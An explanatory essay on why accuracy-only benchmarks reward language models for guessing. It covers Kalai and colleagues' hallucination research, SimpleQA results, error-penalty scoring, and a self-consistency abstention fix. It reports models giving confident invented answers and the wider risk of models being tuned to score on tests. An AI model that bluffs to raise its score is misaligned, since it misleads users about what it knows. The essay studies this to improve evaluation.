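# How accuracy leaderboards hold back trustworthy language models

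## What hallucination, abstention and adoption mean here

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by computing which words are likely to come next and writing them out one after another. ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek are chatbots that run on such models. Some of what these models write is false but reads as smoothly as the rest, which researchers call hallucination. Researchers have published many techniques that reduce it, but even the leading models still hallucinate. One explanation is that most of the tests used to rank models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that guesses outranks one that declines to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) made this case in a September preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The same four people published a revised, peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy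 incentivizes hallucinations*, in *Nature* in April 2026 (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). Three of the four work or have worked for OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

The *Nature* article opens with three chatbots' answers to the question "What does PGGB stand for?", asked on 11 November 2025. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and added that it trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were made up. A correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain, but "I don't know" or a request for more context would also have been acceptable.

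A hallucination, then, is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. This excludes gibberish, which is not plausible, and a short story that a user has asked for, which is not presented as fact. ChatGPT's reply still counts, even though it began with the true caveat that the letters can mean different things in different contexts, because it went on to present an invented meaning as a common one.

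Researchers first used "hallucination" in machine translation, for output unrelated to the source text, according to Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to any statement that the source document does not support, even a true one. It later came to cover statements that are false about the world. These last two senses can conflict. Suppose a model is given a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. A user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is true, but it counts as a hallucination in the summarisation sense because it contradicts the passage. Liu and colleagues therefore want every test to specify the body of facts it judges answers against. Without that, a claim that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%" means little.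 The dispute over leaderboards mostly concerns questions with one right answer and no source document, so the relevant sense here is falsity about the world.

*Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues for replacing "hallucinations" with "guesses" because the former makes AI systems look mad or incomprehensible. It compares the systems to a student who guesses on a test because a blank answer is certain to score nothing.

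### Counting answers

An abstention is a response that declines to answer, whether by "I don't know" or by asking for more context. With this third category, every response to a factual question is correct, wrong or an abstention, and the three shares add up to 100%. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, which means that abstentions count as failures. The error rate is the share of all questions that it answers wrongly. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a web page that accompanied the preprint, gives these figures for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

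| Model | Correct (accuracy) | Wrong (error rate) | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

The two models have nearly the same accuracy, but the other two columns show how differently they behave. The o4-mini model answered almost every question and was wrong three times in four.

OpenAI treats the error rate as the hallucination rate, but using a different denominator can produce quite different numbers. Of the questions each model attempted, gpt-5-thinking-mini got about 54% wrong and o4-mini about 76%. That gap is much narrower than the one between their error rates, 26% and 75%, so a published "hallucination rate" is hard to interpret without knowing its denominator. The three-way split is also crude because it has no place for an answer like "I would guess 1847, but check". Kalai and colleagues concede in *Nature* that better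 tests ought to handle such hedged answers.

Calibration is agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right. A weather forecaster, for example, is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecast a 30% chance of rain. A calibrated model can still be inaccurate and can still hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that answers every question wrongly with 0% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, but a user who ignores the confidence figures receives only falsehoods. Calibration also does not require much knowledge. OpenAI points out that a small model with no knowledge of Māori can simply answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, whereas a model with a little knowledge of it has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

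*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) traces the word "benchmark" to land surveying, where it meant a physical mark used as a reference point for measuring heights. In AI, a benchmark is a standard set of test items with a rule for scoring the responses. Because the conditions stay constant, evaluators can attribute differences in scores to the systems themselves, a principle that *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025) treats as central to the method. One example is SimpleQA, which has 4,326 questions, including one that asks in what years the Mexican politician Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president.

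A leaderboard is a public ranking of models, usually by benchmark score and sometimes by users' votes. It saves readers a great deal of work, but it may reflect only a small share of the available tests. HELM, a well-known testing framework, contains hundreds of evaluations, while its flagship leaderboard uses five. *Reality Check* (2025) warns that over-reliance on leaderboards can lead to overfitting, in which developers tune a model to do well on the test in ways that make it perform worse in real use.

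### The two stages of training

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. The first, pretraining, gives it a general command of language and a large stock of information. The model is a neural network, a web of simple calculating units, and the strengths of the connections between them determine its output. During pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a text, and an algorithm adjusts the connections to make the token that really came next more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model can continue any text plausibly, but developers have not yet trained it in how to respond to people's questions.

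That comes in the second stage, post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, they let the model produce answers and reward the desirable ones. The reward may be based on human preferences, or on an automatic check for tasks with verifiable results, such as mathematics and programming. Reducing hallucination is often one of the aims, and Kalai and colleagues credit post-training in their preprint with removing many common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers typically alternate between these techniques and rounds of testing until they are satisfied with the results. The choice of test therefore matters well before anyone publishes a ranking.

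### Why predicting text yields false facts

A base model repeats falsehoods from its training text, but it would produce falsehoods even if every sentence in that text were true, because some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern it could learn. Spelling does follow patterns, so a model that has seen enough text rarely misspells a word. OpenAI compares this to training a program on photographs of pets. The program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no amount of training will let it work out a pet's birthday from a picture.

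Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on errors. A calibrated base model should give false answers at a rate at least about equal to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The share of facts that appear only once in the training text estimates how often a question will call for a fact that the text never supplied. It does not mean that the model fails on the facts it saw once. The reasoning goes back to an estimator of Alan Turing's. Suppose a naturalist has caught a thousand butterflies, and 200 of them are the only specimens of their species in the net. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a species she has never caught is then about 20%. A calibrated base model imitates the text, so it answers about as often as the text would. When asked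 for a birthday that the text never supplied, it produces a date anyway, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. Adding plenty of "I don't know" to the training text does not remove the problem, because the model will abstain only about as often as the text does.

The result rests on several assumptions:

- The facts are arbitrary. Each question has a single right answer, as if someone had drawn it at random from the possible ones, and no other fact gives a clue to it.
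- The training text contains no errors, and there is only one way of writing each fact. Real text breaks both conditions, which the authors expect to push error rates up.
- Questions come up as often in use as they do in the training text.
- The base model is calibrated, in the weak sense that the text it generates and the text it learned from contain equal shares of material to which it assigns a high probability. Whatever gap there is, the bound subtracts.
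- There are many possible wrong answers and a great many training examples.

The last condition matters more than the 20% figure suggests. The formula subtracts an amount that shrinks slowly as the number of examples grows. That amount is about one and a half percentage points with a hundred million examples but nearly twelve with one million, which lowers the guaranteed minimum error rate for birthdays from 20% to about 8%. For very large collections, however, the bound is close to the best possible. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a calibrated procedure that memorises every answer in the text and picks at random for the rest, and its error rate is roughly the share of facts seen once.

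Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship experimentally in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They trained very simple models, which choose each item based on the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films, and varied the share of facts that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. That is half the slope one would expect from the share alone, but the models also became less calibrated, which the bound allows for. In a second experiment, they fine-tuned small language models on invented biographies. When they deliberately worsened calibration by repeating 5% of the training examples ten times towards the end of training, hallucination in one of the models fell by roughly 40%. The direction of the effect is therefore well supported, at least for toy models and models several generations old. Nobody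 has run the same controlled test on a frontier model's pretraining. The published paper lists Kalai and Vempala, who helped develop the theory, as its reviewers.

Not every hallucination comes from a fact that appeared only once in the training data. Chatbots have been notorious for inventing references to books and articles, even though publications tend to be listed many times, on personal pages, in CVs and in other people's bibliographies. Kalai and colleagues suggest that these errors may occur because a neural network stores references less reliably than a database does. Models miscount letters for a similar reason, because they receive text as tokens rather than individual letters.

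The bound applies to base models, which few people use, so it does not show that a finished chatbot must hallucinate. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that never hallucinates. It has a list of stored questions and answers and a calculator, and it says "I don't know" to everything else. It escapes the bound because it is badly calibrated in the bound's sense, abstaining far more often than is typical of ordinary text. Post-training can also make a model less well calibrated. The preprint reproduces OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. Developers could therefore use post-training to teach a model to abstain when it lacks the fact, and they have methods for doing so.

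### Two kinds of adoption

"Adoption" has two meanings in this debate. When Kalai and colleagues write that lower accuracy "impedes adoption", they mean the adoption by model developers of techniques that reduce hallucination and tests that reveal it. The preprint quotes a statement in Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, that hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community".

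The other meaning is adoption by users, which is whether organisations and individuals come to depend on AI systems for work in which a false statement does harm. How widely AI is used is a poor measure of this. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, general-purpose AI has spread faster than many earlier technologies in some places, while its systems still sometimes provide false information. A law firm that lets its staff draft emails with a chatbot has adopted AI, but the firm can rely on the chatbot only if it can also use it to search for precedents without checking every citation.

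The two kinds of adoption involve different people, and neither guarantees the other. A developer can build a model that abstains sensibly, but customers may still prefer a rival that answers everything. Customers can also use a system whose developer has done little about hallucination, because they cannot see the difference from outside. For example, a company that builds a customer-service chatbot on another firm's model can add a web search or a filter, but it did not choose how readily the model guesses and cannot learn this from a leaderboard's accuracy score.

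## How right-or-wrong scoring makes guessing pay

Suppose a model's best answer to a question has probability p of being right. Binary scoring gives one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including abstaining. Answering therefore earns p points on average, so it scores better than abstaining whenever p is above zero. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model with no information about the subject earns a quarter of a point on average by picking at random.

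In *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues prove that under right-or-wrong scoring, some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer. They assume a finite list of plausible answers, at least one of which is correct. The test-taker cannot consistently give every answer on the list zero probability, so at least one has a positive expected score, while abstaining scores zero. Even a poorly calibrated model, with badly mistaken beliefs about its own knowledge, has nothing to lose by answering.

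The gain from guessing can be very small, however. A random date has one chance in 365 of matching a birthday, and a random edit to a program has almost no chance of fixing it. In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, a position paper on abstention, Ravikumar (2026) argues that even a blind guess scores better on average than abstaining on multiple-choice tests, but that on tests with open answers, guessing helps only if the model has some idea of the answer. In both cases, a wrong answer is penalized no more than an abstention.

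### Charging for wrong answers

The classic remedy is to deduct L points for each wrong answer, while a correct answer still earns 1 and an abstention 0. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − L(1 − p) points on average, which is above zero when p exceeds L/(1 + L). This value is the confidence threshold, t. The penalty that produces a chosen threshold is L = t/(1 − t).

| Error penalty (L) | Confidence threshold (t) | Average score for an answer 60% likely to be right | Average score for an answer 80% likely to be right |
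|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The 2025 preprint lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75. This is a misprint, because the preprint's formula gives 0.75/0.25 = 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.

A tester can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving t points for an abstention and zero for an error. If abstaining earns 0.75 points, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. The two schemes are equivalent because subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t gives the scores used with negative marking.

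Exam boards have long penalized wrong answers. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues mention India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams, the Mathematical Association of America's contests and earlier versions of the American SAT. On a question with four options, a penalty of a third of a point brings the average score for a blind guess to zero.

In computing, the idea comes from research on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) assigned separate weights to errors, correct recognitions and rejections, where the machine declines to identify a character. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) then set out the trade-off between errors and rejections and the best rule for rejecting, which later researchers call Chow's rule. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of the field, traces the rule to the 1970 paper. In the form given by *Regression with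 Cost-based Rejection* (2023), the penalty is 1 for an error, 0 for a correct answer and c for a rejection. The machine should reject whenever the probability of its most likely answer is at or below the threshold t = 1 − c. Binary scoring is the special case in which c equals 1, so declining carries the same penalty as being wrong and the threshold is zero.

Chow's rule assumes the probabilities are known, but a language model has to estimate them. If a model is 90% sure of answers that are right only half the time, it will lose points under any penalty between 1 and 9 because it will answer when it should abstain. Error penalties therefore reward calibration as well as knowledge, whereas under binary scoring a model's confidence doesn't affect whether it should answer.

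### Two models on SimpleQA

SimpleQA shows how much the choice of scoring rule can matter. In its standard grading, a language model labels each response correct, incorrect or not attempted, and users of the test can combine the three shares as they like. Kalai and colleagues note that developers often report accuracy alone, against the intentions of the test's creators. They cite Google's announcement of Gemini 3 as an example.

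For the *Nature* article, they put all 4,326 questions to GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, two small OpenAI models from 2025, first with the bare question and then with an added instruction explaining that only correct answers earn credit. These were new runs at default settings, so the shares differ somewhat from the figures OpenAI published earlier.

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
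| GPT-5-mini | Question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Only correct answers count | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Only correct answers count | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When the prompt contains only the question, o4-mini's accuracy is 4.6 percentage points higher than GPT-5-mini's, so a leaderboard that used accuracy would rank it higher. It gave about 200 more right answers than GPT-5-mini, but also about 2,400 more wrong ones.

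A very small penalty for wrong answers puts GPT-5-mini ahead of o4-mini. If the penalty is L, GPT-5-mini scores 0.160 − 0.208L per question and o4-mini scores 0.206 − 0.768L, so the two are equal when L is about 0.08. Anyone who thinks a wrong answer does even a tenth as much harm as a right answer does good should therefore prefer GPT-5-mini. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5-mini scores about −0.05 and o4-mini about −0.56, and a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would beat both by scoring 0. GPT-5-mini was cautious only in comparison with o4-mini. It was right on about 43% of the questions it attempted, and a model needs 50% to break even at a penalty of 1.

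In the second pair of runs, GPT-5-mini was instructed that only correct answers counted. It almost stopped abstaining and overtook o4-mini in accuracy, by 21.8% to 20.2%. Both this gap and the earlier one in o4-mini's favor are larger than chance would readily produce (p < 0.01). The original accuracy ranking therefore favored the model that guessed more, even though GPT-5-mini could give more correct answers when it rarely abstained.

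These figures also suggest that GPT-5-mini had abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. In the run where it abstained less, it attempted about 62 percentage points more of the test but gained under 6 points of accuracy, so only about 9% of the extra answers were right. (This is a net figure, since some of its other answers may also have changed between runs.) A user would have received roughly ten false statements for every true one among those extra answers, even though the model's accuracy score rose.

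### Stating the rules in the question

The added instruction made SimpleQA an open-rubric test. Kalai and colleagues call a question open rubric if it makes clear how the grader will score errors and abstentions, and closed rubric if it doesn't. For a penalty of 1, an open-rubric question might include the instruction that correct answers receive 1 point and incorrect ones −1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. With no penalty, the instruction is to make a best guess if unsure.

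Testers have usually applied penalties for wrong answers only when marking, without telling the model. The model then has to guess how bad an error is, and there is no agreed answer. Inventing the expansion of an acronym does less harm than inventing a weight limit for a lift. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but gives no numbers. The "net score" in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 deducts a full point for an error, which implies that a model should answer any question when it is more than 50% confident. If a hidden penalty implies a threshold of 90%, a model that sensibly answers at 60% will score badly, but not because it lacks knowledge or judgement.

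Stating the penalty removes this ambiguity. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues argue that no single model can be best at every hidden threshold unless it is always right. If the instructions state the threshold, the best policy is always to answer when the chance of being right is above it and abstain otherwise. The exact thresholds then matter less, and a tester could even pick them at random. Kalai and colleagues credit Wu and colleagues (2025) with an earlier use of prompts that state the penalty, and further propose adding such statements to the popular benchmarks themselves. The four frontier models on which they later tested a fix for hallucination abstained more as the stated threshold rose, with one exception.

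An open-rubric test measures whether a model can follow a stated confidence threshold, but people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers. The test doesn't measure whether the model would choose sensible, different thresholds for a question about medication and a pub quiz. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this in *Nature* and still see a use for closed rubrics whose penalties fit the context.

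### How ten benchmarks treat "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues looked at four prominent leaderboards in mid-2025 to find out how common binary scoring is. Two of them, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine tests that other researchers created. The other two, for SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, each cover a single test. The four leaderboards use ten benchmarks in total.

| Benchmark | Task | Basis of the score |
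|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | Multiple choice |
| MMLU-Pro | Questions from many subjects | Multiple choice |
| MuSR | Multistep reasoning | Multiple choice |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 23 varied tasks | Multiple choice or exact match |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | Match with the reference answer |
| MATH, level 5 | Competition mathematics | Match with the reference answer |
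| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in over a hundred subjects | Multiple choice or match with the reference answer |
| IFEval | Writing to instructions, such as "no commas" | Checks on each instruction |
| SWE-bench | 2,294 software problems from GitHub | Whether the patch passes the tests |
| WildBench | Requests from real users' chats | Marks from 1 to 10 by a language model |

Nine of the ten benchmarks give no credit for abstaining. The exception is WildBench, but its marking scheme may still favour a guess. A response that does not help the user solve the problem in a meaningful way gets 3 or 4, while a "fair" response gets 5 or 6 even though the scheme says it may contain factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below a reply with invented facts. This is the paper's reading of the marking scheme, which was not tested by submitting abstentions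 to WildBench's grader.

Graders in some of the other tests also add to the incentive to guess. When a language model grades answers against a reference, it sometimes accepts a long wrong answer, so an answer's chance of being marked correct can be higher than its chance of being true. Errors in the questions have a similar effect. Ravikumar cites an audit that found errors in about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. If none of the options is right, declining to choose is the best response, but it still scores zero.

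Ten benchmarks are a small, deliberately chosen sample. HELM as a whole includes tests on which "I don't know" is the right answer. One such test is BBQ, which measures social bias; one of its questions describes a Christian and a Muslim running from a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. But BBQ is on HELM's safety leaderboard, and HELM's website lists the capabilities leaderboard first. Developers also used many of the ten tests in their own reports; Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro included GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam.

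### Why calibration error does not fill the gap

Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error alongside accuracy, and this second figure can look like a measure of hallucination. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe the test in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. It has 2,500 questions, and models must give a confidence from 0% to 100% with each answer. Calibration error measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are right. GPT-4o had an accuracy of 2.7% and a calibration error of 89%, while GPT-5 had 25.3% and 50%.

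A model that is right 3% of the time can have a calibration error of 89% only if it states high confidence in a great many wrong answers. But calibration error is a poor measure of hallucination. As the earlier example showed, a model that gives only wrong answers, all with 0% confidence, has no calibration error. The error is at its maximum for a model that never hallucinates if it states 0% confidence in answers that are always right.

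The test also requires an answer to every question, so it cannot show whether the model would have withheld a doubtful answer. A drop in calibration error is hard to interpret too. If a model claims 95% confidence in every answer and its accuracy rises from 3% to 25%, its calibration error falls from 92% to 70%, even though it is just as willing to bluff.

The organisers kept only questions that the frontier models of the day had failed to answer. Even a model that was well calibrated on ordinary questions would tend to look overconfident on this set, because its own failures, or those of similar models, had helped to select the questions.

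### The tests in use in late 2026

Most of these ten benchmarks are no longer central to at least one widely used ranking, the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reports that version 4.0 was introduced because the best models had become so good at the older tests that the scores no longer separated them. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that this version kept Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA Diamond, a harder portion of GPQA. Both were still in the index in August 2026. Version 5.0, which Artificial Analysis was using by October, lists GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and the original Humanity's Last Exam as legacy tests. Humanity's Last Exam is the only one of the ten still in the index, as a 1,000-question version called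 HLE-Diamond.

The scoring has changed much less than the tests. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the firm's account of its methods, describes nine tests in version 5.0:

- **Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science** have an agent, a model that carries out a task in several steps with software tools, work through a computer's command line. It passes or fails. Together they make up 25% of the index.
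- **FrontierCode 2.0** (15%) asks for changes to real software projects. Failing any one of certain essential checks reduces the score for the task to zero.
- **AutomationBench-AA** (5%) has agents automate office work. A task earns nothing if the agent breaks a safety rule along the way.
- **GDP.pdf** (5%) asks questions about long documents and gives credit only if the answer meets every criterion.
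- **HLE-Diamond and CritPt** (20% together) count the share of answers that are right at the first attempt.
- **AA-Briefcase** (15%) ranks models by comparing the quality of their finished work in pairs.
- **AA-Omniscience** (15%) tests factual knowledge. Two-thirds of its weight goes to accuracy and the remaining third to the hallucination rate, which here means the share of the questions a model did not get right that it answered wrongly instead of abstaining.

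Only that last third, 5% of the whole index, explicitly rewards abstaining. AA-Briefcase is harder to classify, because admitting a gap in the evidence might help or hurt a report when it is compared with another. AutomationBench-AA treats some actions as harmful but scores them no lower than an honest refusal to attempt the task. Ravikumar's paper of September 2026 lists MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K as the benchmarks that dominate leaderboards. That list looks out of date, since none of the four is in version 5.0, but most of their replacements follow the same rule.

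Replacing easy tests with hard ones also preserves the incentive to guess. Models rarely have to guess when they are confident of nearly every answer on a benchmark, but testers then replace the benchmark with one on which models are often uncertain.

There is a good case for not penalising failed attempts in coding and agent tests. When it launched AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that a model should never make up facts, but that attempts which might not work are useful in other settings, such as writing a new software feature. A programmer who tests a broken patch quickly learns that it doesn't work and loses only a little time, so the penalty should be close to zero. This argument depends on somebody checking the work. SWE-bench gives zero both to an agent that reports it could not find the fault and to one that claims a successful repair but hands over broken code. The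 difference matters a great deal to a user who does not have a full set of tests, or whose agent is working on live records that it cannot restore.

### Does the best policy for a test become the model's policy?

The derivation shows which policy earns the highest score for a test-taker that knows the scoring rule and wants the points. A language model may not be such a test-taker. Developers might train it for different goals, or it might guess for reasons unrelated to tests, since pretraining alone already produces false answers.

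Developers can evidently make a model more cautious even when the rankings reward guessing. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini when nearly all the prominent benchmarks used binary scoring, yet the model left 63% of SimpleQA unanswered, which lost it first place on accuracy. Kalai and colleagues write that current evaluations leave language models "always in exam mode". That describes o4-mini well, since it guessed almost every time whether or not the instruction told it to. But GPT-5-mini changed its behaviour completely when it was told that it was sitting an exam, so it cannot have been in exam mode before. This comparison of two models cannot show how many others developers would have made more cautious without the rankings.

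The incentive to guess is also stronger on some tests than on others. On SimpleQA, guessing added almost 6 points to GPT-5-mini's accuracy, enough to change its rank. Guessing should help far less on SWE-bench, because a patch written without understanding the fault will almost never work. Multiple-choice tests often don't let a model decline to answer, and the habit of picking an option on them may not carry over to a user's open question about a person's date of birth. This is an empirical question that the proof does not settle.

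Ravikumar separates three points at which scoring could influence a model. During training, the reward can favour answers over abstentions, as it does when developers train on a benchmark with right-or-wrong scoring. When choosing a model to release, a company can compare the scores of finished candidates and pick the one that guesses more. The company can also decide how cautious a product should be, considering the consequences of an error in medicine or law. Public benchmarks mainly affect the choice of which model to release, and they affect training only when they are also used as training data. Ravikumar adds that post-training for honesty has narrowed the gap in deployed models even without help from the leaderboards.

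Kalai and colleagues claim that developers effectively optimise benchmark scores throughout development, including when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. Three of the four have worked at OpenAI, so they are well placed to know, but the article gives no example of a company rejecting a more cautious model because of its scores.

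## Why developers pass over fixes that lower accuracy

A developer that selects models by accuracy has a reason to reject any fix for hallucination that reduces the number of right answers. Kalai and colleagues measured this reduction for the *Nature* article in February 2026 by applying one simple fix to four leading models and comparing the scores with and without it.

The fix relies on the tendency of a model's inventions to change from one attempt to the next. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked the DeepSeek-V3 model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to answer only if it knew. The model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. (His birthday is in the autumn.) A model that had learned the date would probably have repeated it, so disagreement between answers is a sign of guessing. The fix has three steps:

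1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model receives the question with both answers and judges whether they agree.
3. If they agree, the first answer goes to the user. If they don't, the user gets "I don't know".

### The cost in right answers

The four models were Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Each responded to every SimpleQA question, and GPT-4.1 graded the responses. Kalai and colleagues report each model's accuracy and its score with a one-point penalty for errors. Accuracy minus the penalized score gives the error rate, and the remaining questions were left unanswered. Each cell in the table below gives the figure for the model alone, then the figure with the fix. The last two columns are calculated from rounded scores, so they may be off by a point or so.

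| Model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

With the fix, GPT-5 gave about 300 fewer right answers and about 1,300 fewer wrong ones. Of the questions it answered, the share it got right rose from about 53% to 75%. The trade-off was worst for Gemini 3 Pro, which lost about one right answer for every two wrong ones it avoided. Even for that model, the fix is worthwhile if a wrong answer does a little more than half as much harm as a right answer does good. Accuracy includes no penalty for wrong answers, so all four models scored lower with the fix.

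The fix was almost certain to lower accuracy because it either passes on the model's first answer or withholds it, and never replaces a wrong answer with a right one. The experiment therefore mainly shows how much accuracy fell and how many errors the fix avoided. Any other fix that only withholds answers will almost certainly lower accuracy too.

Accuracy leaderboards do reward fixes that supply missing facts. A model that looks up a birthday on the web may replace a wrong answer with a right one, which raises its score. Kalai and colleagues list this kind of retrieval among the effective ways to reduce hallucination. One would therefore expect developers who follow the rankings to add knowledge and search but neglect abstention. That would fit the fact that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models but the problem persists. It doesn't prove that leaderboards shaped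 developers' choices, because better knowledge and search are worth having whatever the leaderboards reward.

The fix also leaves many errors in place, because a model can make the same mistake twice. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials, though the right answer is 1. With only two different wrong answers, a pair of attempts will often match and pass the check. The remaining errors still matter when the stakes are high. Based on the figures in the table, GPT-5 scores about zero at a penalty of 3, and Claude Opus 4.5 scores about −0.26. At a penalty of 9, all four models score below zero, so a program that always abstained would beat them.

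### What changes when the question states the penalty

In the second half of the experiment, Kalai and colleagues added the scoring rule to each question. They offered a reward for abstaining, set to match penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. With the rule stated, the fix raised the scores of all four models at every penalty, including zero. The table shows the results for the two lowest penalties, again without and then with the fix.

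| Model | No penalty, rule stated (accuracy) | Penalty of 1, question only | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

All of these differences are far larger than chance would produce (p < 0.00001). Abstaining is pointless when errors carry no penalty, so for the questions in the first column Kalai and colleagues changed the judging prompt to ask the model to pick the better of its two answers. The user always received one of them, so the extra point or two of accuracy came from having a second attempt to choose from. If they had kept the original check, accuracy would have fallen again, for the reason given above.

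"The same fix helps everywhere" therefore overstates the result somewhat, because what helped everywhere was a system that could read the scoring rule and switch between two procedures. Kalai and colleagues would reply that an open rubric is meant to allow this, since the system can't tell which procedure to use if the question doesn't state the rule. A developer could instead set its model to guess on any test known to use accuracy and sell a more cautious version, but the leaderboard would then describe a product that nobody can buy. When the question states the rule, the developer can use the same system for the test and for its customers.

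Explaining the scoring in the question also raised scores a good deal without the fix. At a penalty of 1, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22, about as much as the fix achieved when the question didn't explain the scoring, and GPT-5's rose from 0.05 to 0.18. These models could already withhold some of their doubtful answers, and did so when the question explained the scoring. But without the fix, all four models withheld far too few at penalties of 3 and 9 and scored below zero, even though the question stated the penalty.

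The experiment used SimpleQA, which consists of short factual questions, so the results may not carry over to long reports or computer code. Kalai and colleagues used default settings and did not adjust for differences in cost, so the tables are not a fair comparison of the four companies. They chose the fix because it was simple, and other methods may lose fewer right answers. It's also unclear which OpenAI model they ran. The article names GPT-5, but the instructions published with the code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper Evaluating large language models for accuracy*, list GPT-5.2. Both give the same total cost, $2,778.56.

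A larger limitation is that the scores show only which option a developer would choose if it cared solely about accuracy. Kalai and colleagues did not observe a company making that choice, so the scores do not establish their claim that accuracy is a barrier to adoption.

### The numbers developers publish

Launch announcements suggest which scores developers care about. Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* reports that Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on LMArena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, and scored 37.5% on Humanity's Last Exam and 91.9% on GPQA Diamond. It also cites a score of 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified as evidence of "great progress on factual accuracy". *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified*, a page in Inspect Evals, a public library of AI tests, describes SimpleQA Verified as a 1,000-question revision of SimpleQA that corrects wrong labels, an uneven choice of topics and repeated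 questions.

Kalai and colleagues cite this announcement for accuracy reporting on SimpleQA, although the score comes from the revised test. A single percentage doesn't distinguish invented answers from admissions of ignorance. In the *Nature* experiment, which used the original SimpleQA, Gemini 3 Pro almost never admitted ignorance without the fix.

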